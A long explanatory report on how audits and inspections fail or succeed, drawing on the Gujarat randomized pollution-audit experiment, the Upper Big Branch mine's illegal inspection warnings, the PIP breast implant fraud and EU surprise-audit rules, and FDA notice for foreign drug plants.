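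One mismatch proves little, because a boiler burns harder on some days than on others. An honest auditor's readings would sometimes be higher than the technicians' and sometimes lower, so over many pairs the differences should roughly cancel out, and the auditors' readings should be spread about as widely as the technicians'. If the auditors' readings are consistently lower and cluster just under the limit, the researchers can conclude that somebody is distorting them, even without a confession or a witness.

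At first the researchers back-checked only plants under the new system. Near the end of the second year they also sent technicians to a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without telling those plants' auditors that this might happen. For dust, auditors under the ordinary system reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. The technicians found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. They also recorded more very low readings than the auditors did. An auditor who invents a reading has no reason to make it lower than a pass requires, and a very low one might attract attention.

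The pattern was similar but less extreme in the average across eight water and air pollutants. The table shows the shares for both groups of plants, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Share of readings | Ordinary system: auditors | Ordinary system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
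| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, dust only | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Some false reporting evidently continued, since auditors still recorded more than twice as many dust readings just under the limit as the technicians did.

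When choosing ordinary plants for back-checks, the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new system, which could make the 29-point gap unrepresentative. The gap is probably about right, though, because in a survey of all the plants several months later, 57% of readings at plants under the ordinary system were within the limit, close to the 56% from the back-checks.

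### Did the plants clean up for the auditor?

Plants knew when they would be audited but not when they would be back-checked. A plant could have run its filters or turned down its boiler on the day of the audit, so that even an honest auditor would have recorded less pollution than the technicians found ten days later. The gap would then be due to advance notice, as in the Las Vegas restaurants, rather than dishonest auditing.

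The crowding just under the limit counts against this explanation, because a plant that switches on its filters for the day can't control its emissions that precisely. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the two systems. Audits were by appointment under both, but the gap shrank from 29 points to 5. Unless plants prepared less for audits under the new system, preparation can account for no more than about a fifth of the original gap. Duflo and colleagues expect that plants, if anything, prepared more, since they could no longer count on a friendly auditor.

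In Gujarat, notice mattered much less than the auditor's incentive to report truthfully. Surprise was still useful, but mainly for the technicians' visits, because their readings would have been a poor benchmark if plants had known when to expect them. Surprise visits to a fifth of the plants also cost less than surprise visits to all of them.

Each audit visit has a one-in-five chance of a back-check. If the draws are independent, an auditor has a 49% chance of at least one back-check over the three visits to one plant and a 96% chance over the 15 visits to five plants. An auditor who invents readings everywhere is therefore almost certain to have at least one tested, but has about an even chance of avoiding a back-check at any single plant.

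### Cleaner wastewater, mostly at the worst plants

Plants have a reason to cut pollution if they expect the regulator to learn about it and punish them. To see whether they did, the researchers surveyed both groups between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits. They compared only plants that were not receiving extra inspections under a separate experiment.

Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Roughly the dirtiest fifth of plants made the cuts, and many of them probably remained over the limit.

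The regulator's responses to violations explain this pattern well. Fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power when its inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. Accurate reports were therefore a serious risk mainly for extreme polluters, and a plant slightly over the limit could usually expect a letter or a citation.

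The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction in emissions runs from about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations, and part of the estimate comes from a few plants under the ordinary system with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other samples also showed high pollution.

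The cut was also smaller, and not significant, among plants that had filed audit reports. About three in ten plants in each group filed none in a given year, although the law required them to. The researchers suggest that the dirtiest plants under the ordinary system avoided audits, which would make the remaining ones look cleaner and hide part of the effect. That is plausible, but the most convincing improvement in pollution appears only when the comparison includes plants whose auditors sent the regulator nothing, and audit reform has limited reach if the worst polluters can avoid audits.

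The researchers tentatively estimate that, per plant, the reform cost $1,300 and the cleaner water and air brought benefits of $7,300. The cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the benefit figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how much the reform reduced pollution, so the ratio between them is only rough.

### Which change made auditors honest?

Random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks began together, and the accuracy bonus followed a year later. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not which parts were necessary.

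They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee and still invent readings, or take a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and an occasional back-check would do little to deter them. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still be tempted to skip it. This is good economic reasoning, but the experiment did not test it.

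Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine of them in 2009 and 15 in 2010. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at plants under the new system. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the difference can't be due to the new system attracting more honest or competent firms.

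The extra money alone cannot explain why auditors did the sampling. Auditors under the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the usual price, but doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 more. An auditor who invented the readings would have kept the whole fee. The accuracy bonus was not enough by itself to offset the savings from inventing readings, because the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid. Auditors who did the sampling presumably feared something beyond a smaller payment, such as losing future assignments or their certificates, and only the back-checks could have exposed false readings.

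The evidence for the bonus is more direct. Pollution readings in audit reports from the new system drifted down during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend and to the ordinary plants, when the bonus began at the start of 2010. Since auditors had usually under-reported pollution, the higher readings were probably more accurate. But other things changed at the same time. The researchers had shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, which may itself have served as a warning. The mix of audit firms also changed, with 27 of 34 active firms working under the new system in 2010, compared with 18 of 42 the year before.

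The best hint that back-checks work by themselves comes from the ordinary plants. When the technicians began visiting these plants in late 2010, auditors whose clients had recently been back-checked reported more accurately there. These plants still chose and paid their auditors, so neither assignment nor the central fund can explain the change. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it covers only one season. A cleaner test would assign and pay all the auditors centrally and back-check only a random half of them.

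The experiment also lasted only two years, and nobody checked the back-checkers' work. Over a longer period, back-checkers and auditors may come to know one another, and the researchers warn that they could eventually collude.

### More inspections, little change

A separate experiment tested whether sending the regulator's own inspectors more often would improve compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

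When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, so most random visits went to plants with little reason to fear a penalty. The regulator treated moderate violations lightly, and an extra visit to a plant polluting at one and a half times the limit was unlikely to lead to a heavy penalty.

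To separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of randomness, the researchers modeled how the regulator picks plants and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as random ones. This figure depends on the model being right, whereas the small effect of the extra random visits is an experimental result.

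Random visits are the better way to measure how common a violation is, but they deter violations poorly when only a few plants face serious penalties and the regulator already has some idea which plants those are. In the model by Varas and colleagues, random visits lead a firm to make its full effort, but a bad result in that model always damages the firm's reputation, whereas it did little damage to most of the Gujarat plants.

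The back-checks were also random, yet they seem to have worked, probably because they tested auditors instead of plants, and every auditor had a certificate and future income to lose. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Truthful audit reports are one way to get that information, and they could help inspectors decide which plants to visit.

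### How far the result travels

The same conflict of interest exists outside pollution auditing. Companies usually hire their own financial auditors, bond issuers often pay for their own credit ratings, and AI developers that pick and pay their own reviewers put them under the same pressure. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They caution that the right reform depends on the market. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year may suit that field better. In a market with a few large audit firms, each has more reputation to lose, though the researchers point out that this did not keep US financial reporting reliable.

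Back-checks are also limited by what can be measured. They worked in Gujarat because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number. An auditor's judgement that a firm has an adequate safety culture is much harder to check this way, because two honest auditors might disagree about it.

India has since adopted part of this idea nationally, through the Environment Audit Rules that the environment ministry issued on 29 August 2025. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the rules assign auditors to projects at random and bar them from projects in which they have a personal, financial or professional interest. A legal critique in Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors'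 credibility. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled fees, so that projects do not pay their auditors directly, and for regulators to re-audit some projects according to risk. The Gujarat results support both proposals. A randomly assigned auditor can still save money by not taking samples, and the regulator is unlikely to find out without a second measurement.

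## Upper Big Branch: a mine that was warned of surprise inspections

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because plants didn't know when the technicians would come. US law tries to make coal mine inspections equally unpredictable. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, or Mine Act, forbids giving anyone advance notice of an inspection. At the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, guards and dispatchers broke this rule for years. On 5 April 2010, an explosion there killed 29 miners in the largest US coal mine disaster in 40 years.

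Massey Energy owned the mine, and its subsidiary Performance Coal Company ran it. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspected the mine and later investigated the disaster. In *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, Page, Watkins and colleagues reported the agency's findings from about 88,000 pages of documents and interviews with 269 people. They concluded that the explosion began at the shearer, a machine that cuts coal with large rotating drums. The shearer was cutting sandstone with worn bits and without seven of its water sprays, and the friction probably ignited a small pocket of methane, a gas that seeps out of the rock. The burning methane then set off the coal dust that lay throughout the mine. Operators are supposed to spread rock dust, usually powdered limestone, to keep coal dust from burning, but 90.5% of the 1,353 dust samples that investigators took where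 the flames reached contained too little of it.

MSHA had an interest in stressing the company's deception, since its own inspectors had failed to prevent the disaster. But its account of the warnings doesn't depend on its word alone, because a criminal jury later heard the evidence. A separate panel, appointed by the governor of West Virginia and led by a former head of MSHA, blamed the company first, but also MSHA and the state's mine inspectors (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011, *Upper Big Branch*).

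### From the front gate to the coal face

The mine's front gate was a substantial distance from the mine. When an inspector arrived at the gate, the guard announced it over a radio that managers, other guards and miners underground could hear, according to the appeals court's opinion in the security chief's case, *United States v. Stover* (Cogburn, 2012). Dispatchers also called the foremen by radio or mine phone. Several dispatchers told investigators that senior managers had ordered these calls, and one described them as simply part of the job. Bobbie Pauley, a former miner and dispatcher, testified that miners who got the warning would "make sure you were running legal" (*Massey Warning System Kept Miners a Step Ahead of Inspectors*, Claims Journal, 2015).

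Crews used the time to spread rock dust and to tighten the curtains that steer fresh air to the coal face. Managers also sent extra air to the section where the inspector was heading, which left less for miners working elsewhere. If a crew couldn't fix a hazard in time, the foreman stopped production, so the inspector never saw the section cutting coal in that condition.

The extra air was an especially effective trick because it made accurate measurements misleading. An inspector with a good instrument would have recorded the right airflow for that place and hour, but not the airflow the crew worked in on other days. The extra air also made the rest of the mine more dangerous during the visit.

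Miners could have told the inspectors what an ordinary shift was like, and MSHA ran a hotline for anonymous complaints. The hotline received no complaints about underground conditions at the mine between June 2006 and the explosion. Miners testified that they feared losing their jobs. One foreman said that Massey punished people who complained by moving them to the night shift or to a mine with a low coal seam.

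### Two sets of books

An underground mine is too large for a few inspectors to watch, so the law requires the operator to examine it as well. The operator's examiners must check for hazards before and during every shift, and must check some areas once a week. They must record what they find in an examination book that inspectors and miners can read. MSHA says in its summary of the investigation that inspectors have to rely on this book to guide their physical inspections. Leaving a hazard out of the book therefore hides it and may also lead inspectors to check other areas instead.

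Foremen at Upper Big Branch also wrote production and maintenance reports, which the company did not show to inspectors or ordinary miners. Managers read the production reports to learn how much coal each shift had cut and why it had stopped cutting, so a foreman who had lost an hour to bad air had good reason to write that down. Investigators found some entries of this kind in the internal reports but not in the examination book.

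| Date in 2010 | Place | What the internal report recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Headgate 22, a working section | Very little air at the coal face, because a wall that separates two air streams was down |
| 1 March | Shearer | Eight water sprays missing from the cutting drums for the rest of the shift |
| 2 March, day | Headgate 22 | An inspector had stopped the section because it had too little air |
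| 2 March, evening | Headgate 22 | Crew spent 25 minutes clearing methane, from 1.5% down to 0.3% |
| 16 March | Headgate 22 | Too little air for about an hour, because doors elsewhere had been left open |

Investigators compared the two reports for the same section, date and shift, looking for hazards that appeared in only one. In June 2011 they showed some of the pairs to the miners' relatives. In one pair, according to the Associated Press (2011), the production report recorded that the mining machine had stopped because of ventilation trouble and methane, while the official report mentioned no problem with gas. Keeping several books is legal, as MSHA's coal administrator Kevin Stricklin explained at a public briefing covered in Safety and Health Magazine's *MSHA*, but leaving hazards out of the official one is a violation.

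Page and colleagues list about 20 such entries between September 2009 and March 2010, but they don't say how many shifts they compared, so readers can't tell how often foremen left hazards out. The method also misses any hazard that nobody wrote down anywhere. But several witnesses said that managers had pressed them not to record hazards in the official book, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation.

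The official book omitted the low air and methane in the table, but it had many entries about dirty conveyor belts. In the month before the explosion, examiners recorded on all 90 producing shifts that one belt needed cleaning. Another official book listed more than 75 hazards over three months, with only six marked as corrected. The omissions seem to have been selective, and they hid the air and gas problems that would have stopped production.

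Other records were false or incomplete too. An audit after the explosion raised the mine's 2009 lost-time injury rate from 5.81 to 10.24, against a national rate of 4.04. One examiner's gas detector had not been switched on since 18 March, although he was due to carry out a weekly examination on the day of the explosion. MSHA could have discovered that earlier if its inspectors had compared the signatures in the examination book with the detectors' stored data, which is harder to falsify.

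### What inspectors found despite the warnings

MSHA's inspectors knew that Upper Big Branch had serious safety problems. From January 2009 to the explosion, they spent about 2,090 hours there on regular inspections, roughly a quarter of that time in the sections where crews cut coal, and issued more than 500 citations. In the 2009 fiscal year, the mine received more orders for "unwarrantable failure", a category for more serious and negligent violations, than any other US coal mine. From the start of 2009, inspectors also recorded 49 violations of the rules on combustible material and rock dust, which cover the conditions that later let the explosion spread through the mine.

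Some of the most dangerous conditions could not have been hidden even with a warning. Investigators measured piles of loose coal and dust up to 12 feet long, 7 feet wide and 4 feet deep. In the passage where the explosion started, the company had put up one row of roof posts instead of the required two, and the roof had fallen and probably restricted the airflow. A crew can't shovel out months of coal or set a long row of posts while an inspector travels from the gate, so anybody who walked that passage would have seen the problem even if the crew had been warned.

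McAteer and colleagues therefore criticise MSHA for failing to use all its enforcement tools. They attribute the state's weak enforcement to too few staff, too little money and a lack of political support for strict standards, according to KUNC's *Report Blasts Massey for Deviance in Safety Culture* (2011). Genuine surprise inspections would have given inspectors a more accurate picture of the air, the gas and the way crews worked, but they would not have made MSHA act more firmly on the violations it had already cited. Gujarat's regulator had a similar problem with moderately polluting plants. The evidence doesn't show whether the advance warnings or the weak enforcement mattered more at Upper Big Branch.

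### Prosecutions and a settlement

The first person to go on trial was Hughie Elbert Stover, the security chief. He had told investigators that guards did not announce inspectors, although he had ordered them to do so. In October 2011 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of trying to destroy documents. The guards had routinely logged the illegal warnings, and in January 2011 Stover told one of them to throw the records away. The guard put them in a rubbish compactor and then told a grand jury, and FBI agents recovered them because nobody had emptied the compactor. The judge sentenced Stover to three years in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* (2012), and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

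Gary May, the mine's superintendent, pleaded guilty in March 2012 to conspiring to impede MSHA and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. He admitted warning of inspections, often in code phrases, and hiding poor airflow, piles of coal and missing rock dust before inspectors reached them. He also ordered a false entry in an examination book and told miners to rewire a methane detector so that a machine could keep running, according to the Justice Department's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*. Prosecutors charged another Massey executive, David Hughart, with conspiring between 2000 and 2010 to give miners at other Massey operations advance warning of inspections, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Ex-mine official sentenced in Upper Big Branch case*.

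A jury also convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive at the time of the explosion, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. He was sentenced to a year in prison and fined $250,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. An appeals court affirmed his conviction in January 2017, according to a case summary by Wilson.

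Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, agreed to a $209.5 million settlement with the government. Only $10.8 million of it was for civil penalties related to Upper Big Branch, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Upper Big Branch Mine Disaster*.

### How a surprise is lost, and how to keep it

Miners elsewhere kept warning one another of inspections while these cases were in court. In March 2012 the agency's head, Joseph Main, said that current penalties did not seem sufficient to deter the warnings, according to the Department of Labor's *MSHA*, a news release on three recent cases. The four weaknesses below would matter at any large site with a gate, and heavier penalties address only part of the problem.

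Warnings were useful at Upper Big Branch because a radio message arrived at once, while an inspector had to get from the gate to the mine and then travel underground. Inspectors can make a warning less useful by waiting until they are underground to choose a section and keeping the choice to themselves. Several of them could also enter together and measure the air in different sections at the same time. The operator could not then send extra air to all of those sections, because extra air for one is taken from another. Inspectors could also start with things that take longer to fix than the journey takes, such as roof supports and old piles of coal.

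A mine gets more warning when people recognise inspectors on the road. A former construction worker at Upper Big Branch testified that the guard called as soon as inspectors reached a bridge on the way to the mine. At another West Virginia mine in 2012, a truck driver reportedly announced inspectors over citizens band radio. Inspectors would be harder to spot if they used unmarked cars, came from another district, or arrived during a shift change, when traffic is heavy. These measures would shorten the warning by only a few minutes, because inspectors must still identify themselves at the gate.

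If inspections come at regular intervals, a mine can prepare before anyone sees an inspector's car. MSHA inspects each underground coal mine four times a year, and a full regular inspection at Upper Big Branch took between 265 and 529 hours, so after the first day the mine knew that inspectors would probably be back. Mines that release a lot of methane also receive spot inspections, which the law requires "at irregular intervals". From July 2009, Upper Big Branch was due at least one every ten days. MSHA raised this to one every five days on 2 April 2010, three days before the explosion.

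If inspectors treat the minimum of one spot inspection every ten working days as a quota, a mine can relax after each visit, as US nursing homes tend to do. Giving every day the same one-in-ten chance of a visit would prevent that, but about 35% of ten-day periods (0.9^10) would then pass without a visit, violating the minimum. Inspectors can meet the minimum and remain unpredictable by making the required visit and adding others at random, including on the following day. From July 2009, MSHA made nine or ten spot inspections a quarter at Upper Big Branch, more than the minimum, so predictable dates were probably not its main problem there.

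Two weeks after the explosion, MSHA sent inspectors to 57 mines, and it also took over the phone lines at four mines before anybody could announce the inspectors, according to International Coal News. This did not always prevent warnings. At a Kentucky mine where inspectors had seized the phones, they overheard an employee on another line telling workers to shut off the belts because inspectors were outside. An MSHA official told the Press Herald that a mine has so many phones, in the guard shack and the offices, that somebody can call from one while inspectors are on their way to it.

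Monitoring a mine's phone can work better than blocking calls. In April 2012, inspectors at the Paradise No. 9 mine in Kentucky monitored the phone as they got ready to go underground. They heard somebody below ask the dispatcher whether there was "company outside", and the dispatcher said yes. The operator argued that the ban on advance notice did not apply to mine operators and that saying inspectors were at the mine was not notice of an inspection. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in May 2022, according to the Department of Labor's *Federal appeals court unanimously rules Kentucky mine operator illegally gave advance notice*.

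MSHA reads the ban on advance notice broadly. The law firm Ogletree, which advises employers, objects that the agency now treats any communication at a mine that would alert others to its presence as a violation. That is hard on a guard who calls the office for an innocent reason, but a narrower rule would be easy to evade, since May's code phrases were meant to sound innocent.

Inspectors could also look for the effects of a warning instead of the call itself. A mine's records may show when its conveyor belts stopped. If the belts stop within minutes of an inspector's arrival, visit after visit, that is good evidence of a warning.

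### Inspections that reduced injuries

Upper Big Branch is an extreme case, and it does not show that workplace inspections achieve little. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied firms in dangerous industries that California's workplace-safety regulator picked at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. It compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones in the same industry and region and, where there was a choice, of similar size. Each firm had a single site, and the average firm had about 34 employees.

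The researchers measured injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt at work, rather than employers' injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, so a log can show more injuries after a visit even when the workplace has become safer. Levine (2012), who described the study to a congressional subcommittee under the same title, reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

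The researchers found no significant effect on jobs, payroll, sales or survival. The sales estimate is the least certain, with a confidence interval from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. Levine also estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000. Only about $33,000 of that is compensation costs over five years. The rest is indirect costs of injuries, based on an insurer's survey in which executives guessed at those costs.

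Levine called this a randomised trial, the "gold standard". The regulator did choose firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which list it had drawn them from and had to build their own comparison group. Reviewers at the Department of Labor therefore treated the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence as moderate. They noted that the comparison group may include firms the regulator selected but never inspected. They also found that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

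A later trial by the same three researchers used a true lottery and a much larger sample, and found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates that were eligible for inspection by the federal regulator, OSHA, between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to cause missed workdays, measured over the year of selection and the next three. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). It probably understates the effect of inspections slightly, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but by less than the California figures suggest.

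Both studies compare inspected workplaces with workplaces that were not selected for inspection. Neither compares surprise visits with announced ones, so they can't show how much of the benefit depends on surprise. Levine suggests that firms may improve because they fix a cited violation, learn something from the inspector or pay more attention to safety afterwards, all of which could also follow an announced visit. But these improvements require managers willing to act on what the inspector finds. At Upper Big Branch, managers threatened to dismiss crews who stopped cutting coal to repair the ventilation.

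## Breast implants and foreign drug plants: from scheduled to surprise inspections

Inspectors used to give makers of medical devices in Europe, and foreign plants that make drugs for the United States, far more warning than the few minutes that guards at Upper Big Branch illegally gave miners. Europe changed its rules after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for years while passing its scheduled audits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to give foreign drug plants up to 12 weeks' notice of inspections. In 2025 it announced that more of these inspections would be unannounced.

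### How PIP passed its audits

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991. To sell implants in Europe, the company needed certificates from a notified body, an organisation that a national government designates to check manufacturers (the EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems). According to the French health authorities' review of the case, Vie publique's *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, a manufacturer could choose any notified body in Europe. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

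TÜV examined the design file, which specified the implants' contents, and audited PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the file. Notified bodies generally repeated their site audits every year. They sent their reports to the manufacturer, and EU law did not require them to send the reports to the health authorities automatically.

The file named Nusil gel, but PIP filled at least some of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone oil. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP gave its auditors complete documentation for the Nusil gel, including batch records and production instructions, and systematically hid every sign of the other gel. PIP therefore had a documented control over its raw materials, and the auditors could compare the records without finding a contradiction.

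A German patient who later sued TÜV counted eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, she also argued that in that time TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

The French authorities missed the fraud as well. They inspected PIP in 2001, around the time the fraud is thought to have begun, and found a significant number of departures from the rules. They judged the company's answers satisfactory and did not inspect it again until 2010, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

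### The labels on the drums

Surgeons reported five ruptured PIP implants to the French medicines agency in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 32 in 2009. The agency, now called ANSM, says it noticed the rise in late 2009, received a tip from an informant and had several fruitless exchanges with the company. It then inspected the company from 16 to 18 March 2010.

The agency gave PIP notice of this inspection too. Jean-Christophe Born, a chemical engineer who took part, told the criminal court in Marseille that the agency had not suspected fraud and only wanted to understand the ruptures, but he and his colleague carried a photograph of drums of undeclared silicone oil. According to his account, reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin, the inspectors spent the first day studying the design file and touring production rooms that looked entirely normal. The next day, they looked through the fence of a PIP site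 at La Seyne-sur-Mer and saw containers labelled with a raw material they didn't know. When they entered the site and reached the containers a few minutes later, the labels were gone.

The inspectors eventually found labels for an industrial silicone oil. Mas and his development director said the company had used the oil to make about a thousand samples. The inspectors had estimated the quantity of oil at nine tonnes, and Born told the court this came to nine kilograms per implant.

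In another account, given anonymously to Le Quotidien du Médecin, an inspector said he was expected at a different site on the second day but returned without warning to the first. The accounts differ in some details, but in both, PIP had prepared for the inspection it expected, and a small change to the timetable caught staff unprepared. Surprise was not the only reason the inspection succeeded, since Born admitted that he might not have found the drums without the photograph.

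The agency suspended sales of the implants on 29 March 2010. The scandal affected about 300,000 women in 65 countries, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*. In December 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud and counted TÜV among his victims.

### Counting the silicone

An unannounced audit by TÜV might have caught PIP, since staff would have had to hide the drums in a hurry. But they needed only minutes to strip the labels, and a surprise auditor who asked for the batch records would have read the same false records as before.

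The patient who sued TÜV argued that it could have discovered the substitution from PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which an auditor can check even on an announced visit. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each, so it needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If its invoices show purchases of only 10 tonnes and its stocks have hardly changed, about two-thirds of the implants must contain something else.

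A company that expects the check can forge invoices, so the auditor should also ask the supplier how much it delivered. A fraudster would then need the supplier's help, which is much harder than falsifying a batch record. The check works poorly for small substitutions, because waste and changes in stock make the totals imprecise. If PIP had replaced only 3% of its gel, an auditor might have attributed the difference to spillage.

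An auditor could also have bought implants from a distributor or a hospital and had a laboratory test them. PIP could tidy its premises before an audit, but it could not swap implants it had already sold.

### What the courts expected of a certifier

The patients' lawyers raised these omissions in the first French civil case against TÜV. According to Medical Xpress (2013), they condemned the company for never checking the implants, although it could have made unannounced inspections and tested samples. TÜV's lawyers replied that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. TÜV lost and said it would appeal.

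The German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a certifier. The press release *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment* (2017) summarises the EU court's ruling of 16 February 2017. Under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but it left the conditions of liability to national law.

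Under this ruling, a certifier must act on evidence but has no general duty to look for it. A certifier that reads only what the manufacturer shows it will seldom find such evidence without a complaint, an informant or a careless forgery.

Courts then reached opposite conclusions about the same audits. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions that dismissed claims against the company. According to another TÜV Rheinland statement, an appeal court in Versailles held that TÜV could not be blamed for omitting extra measures such as unannounced visits. But in May 2023 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, confirmed TÜV's liability for failing in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. On 29 January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay final compensation to 371 women, most of them British. The sums range from €6,000 to €47,000,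 according to the victims' lawyer, quoted in Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

### Europe makes surprise audits compulsory

Before these cases ended, the European Commission issued guidance to member states. *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) noted that there was no established practice for unannounced audits of device makers. The EU later wrote such audits into binding law with the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which gives the details in Annex IX.

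| | 2013 Recommendation | 2017 Regulation, Annex IX |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance that creates no new obligations | Binding |
| Minimum frequency of unannounced audits | Once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices or suspected faults | Once every five years, at random, under a plan that the certifier keeps secret |
| Checks on the product | Check a recently made device, preferably from the running production line, and test it if necessary | Test a sample from production, take samples from the market, or both |
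| Raw materials | Compare quantities bought or made with quantities of finished products, especially where a swap would be dangerous | Make the same comparison for the highest-risk devices, where appropriate |
| If a sample doesn't match the approved design | Investigate whether the quality system caused the fault | Suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate |

The Regulation is stricter in most respects but allows longer gaps between surprise audits. The fraud at PIP lasted almost nine years, long enough for two or three unannounced audits at a rate of one every three years, but only one or two at a rate of one every five. Certifiers must still make a regular audit at least every 12 months, and they may combine the surprise audit with one of these. Doing so adds little cost, because the auditor makes a visit that was due anyway, without announcing the date.

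The duty to test samples matters more than the frequency of audits because it forces certifiers to examine the product as well as the paperwork, but its value depends on the test used. Under the Recommendation, auditors should use the procedure in the manufacturer's technical file, after the notified body has validated it, and the manufacturer may run the test while the auditors watch. Measuring how far an implant's shell stretches before it tears would have revealed little about the origin of the gel. Auditors need a test whose result would change if the manufacturer had used a cheaper material.

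Both texts still let manufacturers choose their certifiers, and under the Recommendation manufacturers are expected to pay for unannounced audits. Certifiers therefore keep the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove. The Regulation reduces it slightly by limiting a lead auditor to three consecutive years with one manufacturer, but the audit firm may stay.

European lawmakers may now loosen these rules. In July 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of German certification companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that a reform planned by the European Commission would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members earn money from audits, so it isn't neutral. Team-NB (2026), an association of notified bodies, has proposed adapting the rules on unannounced audits and sample tests so that surveillance depends on risk.

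Allocating visits by risk can make each one more useful, as the Gujarat simulations suggested, but the benefit depends on how risk is judged. Breast implants are in the highest-risk class of devices, so a schedule based on device type would have sent auditors to PIP often. A schedule based on the manufacturer's record would probably have sent none for years, because the authorities had received only five reports of ruptures in 2007 and TÜV had found the paperwork in order.

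### Twelve weeks' notice for foreign drug plants

The FDA sends its own inspectors to drug plants, so it has no commercial relationship with the companies it inspects. Its inspectors almost always arrived at American plants without notice. The agency generally announced foreign inspections, however, sometimes 12 weeks ahead, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), GAO warned that manufacturers may have used the time to fix problems. Several inspectors told GAO that notice made it harder to see how a plant operated from day to day.

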